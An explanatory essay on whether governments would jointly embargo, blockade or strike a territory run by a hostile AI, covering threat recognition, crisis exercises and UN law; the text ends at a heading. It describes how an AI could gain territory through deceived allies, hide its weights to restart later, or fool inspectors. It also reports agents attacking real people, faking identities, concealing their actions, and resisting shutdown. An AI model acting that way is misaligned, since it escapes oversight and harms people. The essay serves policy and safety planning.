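# Whether States Would Act Together Against an AI-Controlled Enclave

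## What an AI-controlled enclave is and what acting against it involves

An AI-controlled enclave is a territory where an artificial intelligence (AI) runs the industry, computers and defences, and no outside government controls the AI. No such enclave exists. The idea comes from work on misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept. A misaligned AI would need computers, as well as buildings, power and repairs to keep them running, and people who caught it misbehaving could in principle cut all of these off. Having its own territory would make the AI much less vulnerable to this.

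An enclave would also give the rest of the world a target. Suppose outside governments could still cut off its supplies or destroy it. Whether they would agree to do so is a political question, and little has been written about it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University observes that researchers have worked almost entirely on preventing a loss of control over AI and very little on what to do afterwards. He does not discuss geopolitics himself, except to note that responding to an AI entrenched in many countries would require states either to coordinate or to violate one another's sovereignty.

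### The "AI headquarters" and three ways to get one

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described such a place fairly concretely in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AIs no smarter than people could still overpower everyone through sheer numbers. He assumed that creating the first human-level system takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes about 10^14 per second. The computing power used to create the system would then be enough to run copies for a total of 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to several hundred million copies working for a year each.

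At first, most of these copies would run in a few large server sites. If their hostility became obvious, people could attack or shut down those sites and drastically reduce the number of copies. The AIs would therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", which is property they control where they can safely run servers and factories, do research, and build robots and military equipment. A headquarters can be secret, but an enclave, in the sense that matters for joint action, is a headquarters that has grown into a territory and that outsiders know about.

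An AI could acquire an enclave most quietly through human allies. Karnofsky imagines AIs winning people over with lies, threats or sincere offers of good treatment later, and then giving them valuable inventions and instructions for making money. The allies buy land and rent servers in their own names. Because the site legally belongs to a person or a company, the authorities may struggle to detect the danger and respond to it. Money need not be an obstacle at the start. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, cites North Korea's theft of billions through hacking as a method an AI could copy and improve on. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, made the same comparison in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, but added that nobody builds a nation-scale military out of tens of billions of stolen dollars. An enclave that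 began this way would have to fund most of its growth through trade.

An AI could also offer technology to a host state, the state whose recognised territory contains the enclave, in return for land, power and protection. Shulman thinks countries that lag in AI might be tempted, though Patel doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept.

Open secession is the most violent possibility. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI systems could fight a civil war inside an existing country, and that victory in a weak state could produce an AI state. He relies on research showing that countries with weak political institutions are especially prone to civil war. The AIs could be a swarm of copies, a corporation or a government of quite different systems, provided they can make collective decisions and pool enough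 power to compete with human states.

How the enclave began would affect who would resist its removal. A host government that discovers a hostile site behind a company's name might welcome help, or might prefer to handle it privately. One that had struck a bargain to host the enclave would probably object to any attack, and could use its army and diplomatic partners to protect the enclave from a coalition (a group of states acting jointly against it, with or without a treaty). After a secession, there may be no working host government left to ask. An AI territory would not be proof of bad intent, however. Goldstein suggests that humans might deliberately give AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides have a border they can recognise and respect.

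### Would governments hesitate or unite?

Karnofsky expects an established AI headquarters to buy more property and computing power and build more factories. He thinks it would also gain enough destructive potential and human allies to make people reluctant to attack it, as they are reluctant to attack many fairly small countries today. Outsiders would know that the AIs there wanted autonomy, were gathering resources and had done some unethical things, but he writes that the full scale and nature of the threat "could easily remain ambiguous".

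This account is plausible, though Karnofsky calls that part of his post speculative. It relies heavily on the comparison with small countries, which he makes only in a parenthesis. States leave small countries alone because the victim or its allies might retaliate, the law forbids the attack, and there is usually little to gain. An enclave might also be able to retaliate, but it would not automatically have the legal standing or the record of harmless coexistence, and a growing enclave would give its neighbours a reason to attack that most small countries do not. His point about ambiguity seems stronger because it requires only that governments disagree about what they are looking at, as they often do.

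The opposite expectation is that an outside threat would unite everyone. In December 1985, in remarks that the Reagan Foundation reproduces, Ronald Reagan described telling Mikhail Gorbachev how easy their talks would be if a species from another planet threatened the world, since people would forget their "little local differences". He repeated the idea in 1988, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Reagan's Nuclear Arms Analogy Loses Chicagoans in the Heavens*. Shulman applies it to AI, saying that the United States, the European Union, Russia and China all have an obvious interest in AI not overthrowing every human government.

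It is hard to dispute that states would share an interest in acting against such an enclave, but that alone is not enough to predict that they would act together. Reagan went on in 1988 to say that the world already faced such a threat in nuclear weapons, and to ask why countries did not recognise it and come together. His own example was therefore a common danger that had not produced unity. Shulman raises the shared interest while explaining how the great powers might fail to act on it, because each fears that the others will use AI to get ahead.

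### Embargo, blockade and strike

States that did want to act would have three main tools, and these differ in how much they ask of everyone else.

An embargo is a refusal to trade. Each government applies it at home through its own customs officers, banks and courts, without using military force. But it works only if nearly every important supplier takes part. If ten countries stop selling chips to the enclave and an eleventh sells it as many as it wants, the main effect is to raise the price the enclave pays.

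A blockade uses armed force to stop traffic to and from the enclave, including the traffic of states that never agreed to an embargo. More than 80 percent of world trade by volume moves by sea, according to The Maritime Executive's *"Navalization" of Economic Warfare Turns Trade Routes Into Zones of Force*, so a strong navy can stop much of that trade. Under the rules described in Just Security's *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter* (2026), the blockading state must announce the blockade, apply it equally to ships of every nation, and commit enough force to make it effective. Former naval officers called a blockade an act of war in The Indian Express' *US set to begin blockade on Iranian ports*. That is why the Kennedy administration used the word "quarantine" when its ships surrounded Cuba in 1962.

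A blockade depends on other states tolerating it. The United States began blockading Iran's ports on 13 April 2026, and by 11 June its forces had turned back 135 ships and disabled nine. One of the ships they fired on flew the flag of Gambia, and an attack on a tanker registered in Palau killed three Indian sailors. Just Security notes that the United States has long treated an attack on a merchant ship as an attack on the country whose flag it flies. A coalition blockading an enclave would likewise risk conflict with states outside the dispute.

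It would also need the neighbours' cooperation. Warships cannot close a land border, and Gulf News' *US military targets IRGC weapons routes through Caspian Sea* (2026) describes Iran's use of Russian shipping, Central Asian roads and railways, and Chinese air freight to obtain military equipment. Washington set up a task force against these routes in November, but announced no agreement with any neighbouring government in the task force's first days. An enclave would also export by cable and satellite, far more than Iran does, because much of what an AI has to sell is information, such as software, designs or trading profits. Stopping those exports would mean cutting network links, many of which would run through other countries.

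A strike is an armed attack meant to destroy the enclave's computers, power or factories. Its great political advantage is that one capable state could try it alone, though that state may still want bases, overflight rights and intelligence from others. During the Iran war, Italy refused the United States the use of a key airbase and Spain closed its airspace to military flights, as The Indian Express reported in *US announces Iran port blockade*. The war continued without their help. Such refusals can make a strike slower and more expensive, but they do not prevent it.

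States would find it harder to avoid cooperating once the enclave had been bombed. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which removes it permanently. He describes how an AI could split up its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), hide them on ordinary people's devices around the world, and leave behind a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI once governments relax. Every other country would then have to search its own networks, even after the enclave was destroyed.

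### Why self-sufficiency matters

A blockade works by withholding things the enclave cannot make. It becomes less effective as the enclave approaches self-sufficiency, which means being able to maintain and expand itself without imports or outside labour.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the enclave's machines wear out every year. If its own factories can replace half of those, a perfect blockade shrinks the enclave by about a tenth a year and takes more than six years to halve it. If they can replace all of them, the enclave stays the same size, and if they can build more than that, it grows despite the blockade.

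A blockade may be slow even against an enclave that depends on imports, because the machines already inside would keep running. It would work faster if an essential part were impossible to make locally. Advanced chips are most likely to be such a part. Shulman points out that chip factories depend on enormous supply chains, and that an AI would need very advanced technology to reproduce an industrial base in compact form. Until it had done so, he says, people could still physically destroy its servers and expect that to matter.

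A coalition therefore loses options over time, including the cautious measures that most governments would rather try first. While an enclave still buys its chips, machine tools and spare parts abroad, governments can start with an embargo, escalate to a blockade and keep a strike in reserve. Once it makes all of these itself, an embargo has little practical effect, and governments are left with a strike or a settlement that lets the enclave continue to exist.

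### Five steps, any of which can fail

If a coalition destroys the enclave, every country is safer, including those that sent no ships, lost no trade and took no risk of retaliation. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, because nobody can withhold it from those who did not contribute. Even a government that wants the enclave gone may therefore be tempted to free ride, leaving others to remove it.

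Free riding is only one of the ways in which an effort could fail. Between noticing an enclave and defeating it, states would have to get through roughly five steps:

1. Recognise the threat. Enough governments must conclude that an AI runs the territory, that it is hostile, and that waiting is dangerous.
2. Authorise a response. Leaders need a legal basis they can defend, plus the consent of whichever parliaments, courts or generals could stop them. The UN Security Council can authorise force, and Article 42 of the UN Charter mentions blockade by name.
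3. Recruit the states whose help the plan requires. For an embargo that is most of the enclave's suppliers, and for a strike perhaps only one country with an airbase.
4. Act, while the chosen measure can still work.
5. Sustain the effort until the threat is gone. The Iran blockade lasted under three months before Washington lifted it in June for a preliminary deal, then restored it on 14 July when the deal collapsed, according to 24 Chasa's *Иран*, a Bulgarian summary of agency reports.

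Because the steps follow one another, a coalition could have good odds at each step and still have poor odds overall. If it had an 80 percent chance at every step, and the chances were independent, it would get through all five about one time in three. In practice, the chances would not be independent. An undeniable attack by the enclave would help with recognition, authority and recruitment, and a state that strikes alone skips most of the recruiting. The calculation is therefore only a reason to look at each step separately.

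An exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, shows how much a government's response can depend on the first step, identifying the attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which current and former officials and analysts played senior advisers to the US president. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and nobody knew who was responsible. Players who suspected China wanted to prepare for a clash around Taiwan. But players thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help quickly to lock down networks. They saw that the country could hardly prepare for a clash with China and get its help at the same time.

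### What the evidence consists of

Nobody has observed states dealing with an AI-controlled enclave, so all the evidence is indirect. It includes theory, such as Goldstein's use of a standard model of why wars start, and the history of blockades, sanctions, and coalitions that held together or broke up. The historical cases all involve human opponents. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that defence planning is also based on human opponents, whereas an AI might have quite different motives and be impossible to deter. Laboratory experiments can show how people share the cost of a common defence, but only for small stakes. Tests of current AI systems have found deception and resistance to shutdown, which is relevant to whether a threat could arise but is little help in predicting how governments would react to it.

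Crisis exercises come closest to the actual decision. Girven counts 52 sessions run by RAND across nine scenarios and describes their aim as preparedness rather than prediction. In the four sessions that Smith and colleagues describe, the rogue AI had spread through the world's networks and had no territory to blockade. Every player advised the American president, so the sessions are decent evidence of what Americans might ask of China in such a crisis, but not of how China would respond.

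## Agreeing that the threat is real

Before acting together, governments would have to agree that an AI is in charge of the territory, that it is hostile, and that it is not the instrument of a rival state. A mistake about any of these could do serious harm. If people are really in charge, police or diplomats may be able to deal with them. If the AI is harmless, an attack would ruin a peaceful trading partner. If a rival government secretly controls the territory, attacking it could start a war between states.

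### Why each point could stay in doubt

An enclave that grew out of purchases by the AI's human allies, as Karnofsky imagines, would have owners, directors and engineers. They could show inspectors their contracts and truthfully say that they sign the orders. Outsiders would need to know whether these people could refuse the AI anything important, and they couldn't learn that from land registers or accounts.

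Some governments might instead suspect that people were hiding behind the AI. During 2026, agents built on several companies' models broke into other organisations' computers. Bernard Montel of the security firm Tenable said that calling the agents "rogue" was "a dangerous way of deflecting blame", according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. A government that secretly ran an enclave could likewise blame the AI for whatever went wrong. Rival governments would know this, so they would have little reason to believe a host government that said it had lost control, even if it was telling the truth.

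Trade makes it even harder to identify a sponsor. A state that sells turbines to the enclave, buys its medicines and escorts its cargo ships might own the project, might have agreed to protect it, or might only want the medicines.

Hostility is probably the hardest of the three to establish, because a hostile AI that still needed imports would have good reason to behave well. Suppose governments put the chance that the enclave is hostile at 20 percent. They think a harmless enclave would have a 95 percent chance of going a year without attacking anyone, and a hostile one that was waiting for a better time to attack would have a 90 percent chance. After a peaceful year, they should lower their estimate only to about 19 percent, because either kind of enclave would probably have stayed peaceful.

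### How sure a government would need to be

Even if governments pooled everything they knew and settled on the same probability of disaster, they could still disagree about whether to act.

Let p be that probability, L the loss from the disaster and C the cost of acting. If action is certain to avert the loss, a government that does nothing loses p × L on average, while one that acts bears C. A government should therefore act when p × L is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/L.

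Suppose each state would lose 1,000 units in the disaster. A distant state that does little business with the enclave would lose 50 by acting, so it should act once p passes 5 percent. A trading partner would lose 400, because it would also lose its imports and investments, so its threshold is 40 percent. If both put p at 20 percent, each expects to lose 200 by doing nothing. The distant state should then act and the trading partner should not, even though they don't dispute any fact about the enclave.

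In public, they would probably argue about the evidence anyway, because a government can more easily say that the case is unproven than that it prefers a one-in-five chance of catastrophe to losing its trade. New evidence could still persuade the trading partner, but it would have to be fairly strong. To raise the estimate from 20 to 40 percent, a discovery must be about 2.7 times as likely if disaster is coming as if it is not.

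The rule favors action because it assumes that action would work. If an attack had only a 50 percent chance of preventing the loss, both thresholds would double, to 10 percent for the distant state and 80 percent for the trading partner. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting for better proof, which might be sensible but would give the enclave time to grow stronger.

Governments can reasonably act on weaker evidence when the action would do less harm, which helps reconcile two pieces of advice that seem to conflict. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) argue in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make decision-makers treat loss of control as a security priority. Gruetzemacher wants "extremely high-confidence verification" before governments resort to the most drastic measures. Making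 something a priority does little harm, whereas the measures Gruetzemacher has in mind include shutting down power and production on a large scale, which could disrupt food, water and medicine for billions of people. A strike confined to an enclave would probably fall between the two, since the coalition could keep its own power stations running. An embargo would usually do less harm than a strike, so a government could reasonably support one on weaker evidence.

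Some governments would have political reasons not to acknowledge the threat. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions about a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. The players' own state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the developer meant admitting a failure of governance. A government that had welcomed or financed an enclave would be in the same position, and could agree privately that the AI was dangerous but still resist saying so publicly.

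### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, published in October 2025, is the most detailed evidence on how doubt about the culprit affects a government's choices. Smith and colleagues ran the scenario in four two-hour sessions over two months, beginning in spring 2025, with different players each time. Players played members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

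Fifty people took part. Seven were current or former senior US officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied a good deal between sessions. All eleven players in the fourth had worked in government, while nine of the twelve in the third were junior analysts.

In the first turn, nobody knew who was behind the deadly cyberattack in Los Angeles, which had targeted vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Similar attacks were reported around the world. The second turn was set a week later. Players received confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

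In every session, players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If terrorists were responsible, they thought they might need a broad international coalition and would want China in it. They considered a Chinese attack an act of war that called for a forceful response, which they saw as incompatible with the rapid cooperation with China needed against a rogue AI. If Washington blamed Beijing for something an AI had done, it could therefore lose the partner it most needed.

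Players did find some steps worth taking regardless of who was to blame. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and the military, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A government can do most of this at home without other states' agreement. Similar precautions against an enclave would protect the states that took them but leave the enclave intact.

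Once players knew that an AI was responsible, all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. Despite agreeing on the threat, they also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis.

The exercise is clearly limited as a guide to an enclave because every player was advising the United States and the AI held no territory. An enclave's location would be known, though governments might still argue about who was behind it. The facilitators also settled the central question by telling players who the culprit was. In a real crisis, China would have to trust American evidence or gather its own.

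The deaths in Los Angeles also put pressure on the players, who said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action. If the enclave had never attacked anyone, uncertainty might well have the opposite effect, since each government could assume it had time to learn more.

### An exercise in which the world agreed and still lost

In *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, David Krueger, who writes the newsletter The Real AI, recalls another exercise, held in Washington with well-known AI thinkers and prominent people from government. It drew on *AI 2027*, a forecast in which self-improving AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. The AI openly went rogue, which was about as clear a warning as the players could have had. They agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers.

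The players still lost. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, most players agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone and find a way to expand. They had also switched off the other AI systems that might have helped to fight it.

The story comes from one participant's memory of one session, and the defeat was the players' own prediction of what a superintelligent AI would do next. The rules may also have caused part of the delay. Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* describes an exercise based on the same forecast, in which he played the AI and each half-hour round represented a few months. If the Washington session worked the same way, its players could hardly have shut everything down in a week. Adler rolled dice to determine his character's values and got an AI that was not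 evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. An AI like that might behave well for years and turn dangerous only when someone threatened it.

Krueger's account is still useful because it shows that governments could agree about the threat and fail to stop it anyway. An enclave would be a more concentrated target than an AI scattered across the world's computers, so agreeing late should be less disastrous. That advantage would disappear if the AI sent copies of itself abroad while governments were still deciding.

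### How governments handled a documented case

The organisers of both exercises could decide what was true, but in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to work out what was happening. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour, they had stopped all the tests and isolated the machines.

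Staff then checked all 122 test runs, using automated searches and reading by hand. In ten of the runs, AI agents trying to solve a hacking challenge had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created several fake online identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI told the people and companies affected, published its findings in early August and arranged for the independent evaluator METR to review the case.

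Some of an enclave's human front men might be invented too. The investigation shows that it is much easier to establish what an AI did than why. AISI owned the machines, had a record of the agents' activity and could switch them off, so it pieced together the main events within days. But in August it could not say how far the agent had believed that it was in a fictional test. AISI's follow-up of 23 October returned to the question of why Mythos 5 had attacked the software project. Governments facing an enclave would start without control of the machines, records of the AI's activity or a way to switch it off.

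Officials drew different lessons from the incident. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told The Indian Express that AISI had "caught it and stopped it quickly", and that such cases showed why safety testing mattered. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called this and similar incidents a "serious reminder" of the risks and warned that detecting them afterwards would not be enough.

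By October, an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian government website, and the British government sounded more worried. Narayan said a breach of Britain's own defences was "likely, if not inevitable", according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns*. He urged companies not to release systems they could not control, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026), and said the government would explore strengthening a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament. Professional Security's *Minister on AI, comment* quotes him promising to develop ways to contain incidents that involve AI agents. But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation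 on AI developers. TechRadar reported that month that no company had yet been punished for failing to contain its agents.

Allies also had trouble cooperating. In September, President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until US testing was complete. The British government lobbied the White House and regained access. When asked whether Britain would join calls for more international coordination on AI security, Narayan said it would keep prioritising work with its allies, according to LBC.

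The response to this incident isn't strong evidence of how governments would treat an enclave. The incident did little damage and AISI could stop the agents, so a mild response may have been reasonable. But the incident does suggest that sharing evidence would be difficult. Britain and the United States are close allies with an established testing relationship, and they still had to negotiate over who could examine the models and when. States that distrust each other would find it harder, especially if their evidence about the enclave came from spying.

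### Would a clear warning unite states?

If the enclave openly attacked someone, most governments would raise their estimate of the danger. In the earlier example, the trading partner would join once the shared estimate passed 40 percent. RAND's exercise gives this some support, since all four groups wanted to work with China as soon as they knew an AI was responsible.

An attack would also show governments what might happen to them if they joined the coalition. Suppose it raises the shared estimate of the chance of disaster from 20 to 60 percent, but the trading partner now expects retaliation against its own cities, and its cost of acting rises from 400 to 700. Its threshold would then be 70 percent, so it would stay out even though it now thinks disaster more likely than not. A distant state would still want to act even if its cost tripled from 50 to 150.

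The warning might also be misleading. An AI could route an attack through a rival state's networks or pay criminals to carry it out, which would leave governments in the same position as RAND's players at the start. It could also try to hide evidence of what it had done. In the worst of AISI's cases, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone publicly challenged it.

A clear warning would help most if it came early, from an enclave that could not yet do much harm, but governments cannot count on getting one. A patient AI would try to avoid alarming people until it no longer depended on them, so early warnings are likely to come from AIs that are impulsive or make mistakes.

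### What shared detection could change

Governments have no common way of deciding that an AI is out of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which signs would give the best warning, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends a shared definition, common criteria for detection and better tracking of computing resources. Tracking would be particularly useful against an enclave, which would need to gather many chips in one place.

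Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a warning scale based on seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without permission, pursuing a goal that training instilled by accident, and gradual drift in behaviour. The scale runs from level 0, where AI systems operate normally, to level 5, where human controls on them have failed. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 4, incidents are widespread among systems in everyday use, several indicators appear together, and there is evidence of concealment and measurable harm.

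Two governments could use this scale in good faith and choose different levels. AISI's incident happened during a test, which suggests level 1, but it involved deception, manipulation and concealment aimed at real people, which are closer to level 4. A quiet enclave would be even harder to place. Outside governments would have no control over its AI, as at level 5, but that level also involves large-scale harm or cascading effects on other systems, and an enclave that exported peacefully might have caused neither.

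Gruetzemacher classifies incidents by cause and severity. In an accidental loss of control, systems become too fast, interconnected or essential for people to manage, though no AI set out to escape. He recommends automatic circuit-breakers for these cases, similar to the rules that halt trading when share prices fall sharply. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI deliberately resists people. He says leaders should then authorise increasingly severe measures and maintain each until they have verified that the threat is gone. The mildest of his three classes of severity calls for measures affecting at most one facility, the next for restrictions on networks and computing, and the worst for shutting down infrastructure such as power and production.

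A hostile enclave would be adversarial in this sense, but the label helps only after governments have established that the enclave is hostile. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework. He suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than lesser ones. That seems right for an AI that is shutting down power grids, but much less so for one that sells medicines.

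An international inspection could answer some of the open questions. Inspectors could test human control directly by choosing a server hall and asking the owners to switch it off. They could also compare the site's purchases of chips and electricity with what the owners said it was doing. A failed shutdown test would be more informative than a successful one, because the AI might have decided to let the owners succeed. Somani and colleagues caution that models may behave differently under test than in ordinary use. AI advisers could also mislead governments that rely on them to interpret the findings.

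Even a thorough inspection would produce agreement only if its result were fairly decisive. In the example, both states would leave the enclave alone if their shared estimate fell below 5 percent, and both would act if it rose above 40 percent. Between those figures, they would still disagree about whether to act, however much they trusted the inspectors.

Governments could narrow that gap by agreeing early on what they would do if particular signs appeared, before any of them had much trade with an enclave to lose. Even rivals could prepare in this way to some extent. Smith and colleagues report that players in every session wanted a back channel to China about rogue AI in place before a crisis, because they doubted they could set one up in the time the scenario allowed.

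## Sovereignty and legal authority to act

Governments that agreed about the threat would still need a legal basis for removing it. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to use or threaten force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". This rule would apply unless the enclave were on the high seas or an unclaimed part of Antarctica, because anywhere else it would either lie inside a state or claim to be one.

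Terranova, in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies* (2023), lists three exceptions to the rule against using force on another state's territory: that state's consent, UN Security Council authorisation, and self-defence. The attitude of the state hosting the enclave largely determines which of these a coalition could use.

An embargo avoids the serious legal difficulties of a blockade or a strike. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) points out that states remain free to respond to a threat with economic sanctions, travel bans and refusals of overflight. Trade treaties may restrict some of these measures.

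### When the host asks for help

Legal authority is easiest to establish when the host government wants the enclave gone. It can send its own police and soldiers, or invite foreign ones, without needing a UN vote or proof that the AI has attacked anyone.

The host can attach conditions to its invitation. Under the United Nations' *Definition of Aggression*, which the General Assembly adopted in 1974, foreign troops who break the terms of their stay, or remain after the agreement ends, commit aggression. A host that withdrew its consent partway through could therefore make a lawful operation unlawful. A coalition would want to settle in advance who decides that the AI is gone.

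A state considering intervention would also need to know who is entitled to invite it. If an AI-backed secession had split the country, one claimant to the government might ask for help while another forbade it, and outside states would be tempted to recognise whichever claimant gave the answer they wanted.

Even a valid invitation covers only what belongs to the host. The host can close its own ports and let foreign warships patrol its coastal waters, but it can't authorize them to fire on a third country's ship on the high seas or to cut a cable that lands in its neighbour's territory.

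### When the host objects

A host might refuse because it earns a lot from the enclave, or because the AI's allies have taken over its government. The law barely distinguishes between these cases. Whoever effectively governs a state normally speaks for it, and foreign governments can't remove the state's legal protection by calling its leaders puppets. In Just Security's *Blockading Venezuela* (2025), Michael Schmitt and Rob McLaughlin accept that Nicolás Maduro's government was illegitimate because it had lost an election and stayed in power, but they still conclude that an American blockade would be illegal.

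The coalition would then need the Security Council to act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to the peace. These powers suit an enclave fairly well. Article 39 lets the Council act on a "threat to the peace", so it need not wait for an attack. Under Article 41 it can order states to cut trade and "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which would cover an enclave that exports software by cable. If those measures are inadequate, Article 42 allows force. UN members have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, and a host state can't escape them by arguing that the enclave is a domestic matter.

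Getting a decision from the Security Council would be difficult. The Council has fifteen members, and a resolution needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. A permanent member could therefore veto action against an enclave on its own soil, as could one that traded with the enclave or distrusted the coalition. On 7 April 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz that eleven members had supported, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *The Hormuz crisis* (2026). Any seven members can also block a resolution by not voting for it, which would make the Council an obvious target for bribes.

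If a coalition had the host state's consent or a right of self-defence, a Security Council veto would not take that away. The veto also protects powerful states that act without legal authority. Davit Khachatryan notes in the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* (2026) that nobody tabled a resolution after the American raid on Caracas in January 2026, because the United States would have vetoed it. A coalition that bombed an enclave could expect the same protection if it included a permanent member, but a group of smaller states could not.

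When the Security Council is deadlocked, the General Assembly can take up the matter under the 1950 Uniting for Peace procedure. Two-thirds of the members voting could recommend measures against the enclave. They could not oblige any state to take part, and their recommendation would not clearly make an otherwise illegal attack legal. But it would make joining an embargo politically easier for a hesitant government.

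### Can an AI commit an armed attack?

Without consent or a Council resolution, the coalition would have to rely on self-defence. Article 51 preserves that right "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations", but doesn't specify who must have carried out the attack.

Tsagourias (2025) explains in *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* that the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has treated self-defence as a right that states exercise against other states. On this view, the victim has to connect the attack to a government, for example by showing that the host state ordered it, effectively controlled the attacker, or later adopted the attack as its own. Since no government controls the AI in an enclave, the victim would probably fail unless the host endorsed what the AI had done.

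The victim could also argue that the host was substantially involved in the attack. But in a 1986 case about Nicaragua, the court held that giving rebels weapons and logistical support did not amount to an armed attack. A host that had supplied the AI with land and electricity could rely on that ruling. Tsagourias thinks the court was wrong, arguing that the phrase "substantial involvement" in the 1974 definition was meant to cover support and even toleration. A United Nations account of the drafting offers less support for his view, since it describes delegates reaching agreement by narrowing the text to the sending of armed groups and leaving out organising and supporting them.

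Tsagourias argues that an armed attack is a matter of fact and that the victim may respond whoever the attacker is, without having to find a responsible government. If he is right, an AI with no state behind it can commit an armed attack. Missiles launched from the enclave would surely qualify. According to Terranova, most states would also accept cyberattacks that kill people or cause significant damage as grounds for self-defence.

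This seems the better reading, if only because the alternative would leave a country with no right to stop an AI that was bombing it. But Tsagourias is writing about groups such as Hamas and Hezbollah, whose members are people who clearly mean to attack. A host could say that the AI is a machine and that the deaths were an industrial accident, for which it will pay compensation. Intent has mattered before. In 1987 an Iranian missile hit an American-flagged tanker, the Sea Isle City, and the United States destroyed an Iranian oil platform in response, claiming self-defence. Just Security recounts that the court later raised questions about who had fired the missile and what they had meant to hit. Other states might accept an enclave's claim that one drone crash was an accident, but they would be unlikely to accept the same claim about a series of crashes.

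### The "unwilling or unable" doctrine

Even if the AI has committed an armed attack, its machines are still on the host's land. Some governments say a victim state may attack a non-state group on another state's territory if that state is unwilling or unable to stop the group. Several relied on this argument, openly or by implication, when they bombed the Islamic State group in Syria.

A host state would be unwilling if it was making money from the enclave and refused to act against it, and unable if its army couldn't get past the enclave's defences. In either case, the coalition could attack the AI's power stations and server halls but would have no general right to fight the host. Tsagourias would excuse the incidental breach of the host's sovereignty. But if the host's army defended the enclave, the coalition would be at war with the host, even if it had intended to fight only the AI.

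Many states have never accepted the "unwilling or unable" doctrine. Mexico rejects it as having no basis in Article 51, and Tsagourias cites statements by Brazil, China, Sri Lanka and Vietnam as further evidence that its status is unsettled. Nobody has defined "unwilling" or "unable" or said how much proof is needed, so the attacking state effectively decides for itself whether the test is met.

Terranova worries that AI will make this worse. She writes about people who use AI as a weapon, not about an AI acting for itself. She predicts that the poorest countries will be least able to stop such people, so powerful states could lawfully invade them for being poor. She proposes dropping the word "unable", so that a state that honestly tries to stop an attack keeps its protection even if it fails.

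Her proposal would matter a good deal because weak states are among the most likely hosts. It could leave a country under attack with no lawful response while the host tried, inadequately, to remove the AI. But the change might matter less in an emergency than its wording suggests, because a host that has tried and failed to do so and then refuses competent help starts to look unwilling as well as unable.

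The nearest precedent is probably the Houthis, an armed movement that controls territory in Yemen without being its recognised government. From late 2023 they attacked ships in the Red Sea, and in January 2024 the United States and Britain bombed them, with support from Australia, Bahrain, Canada and the Netherlands. Ten governments justified the strikes as self-defence in a joint statement. According to Just Security, UN Security Council Resolution 2722 took note of states' right to defend their vessels from attack. States can evidently find a legal basis for joint action against a territory that isn't a state. It helped that the Houthis had been attacking ships openly for weeks and that Yemen's recognised government was their enemy.

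### Acting before the first attack

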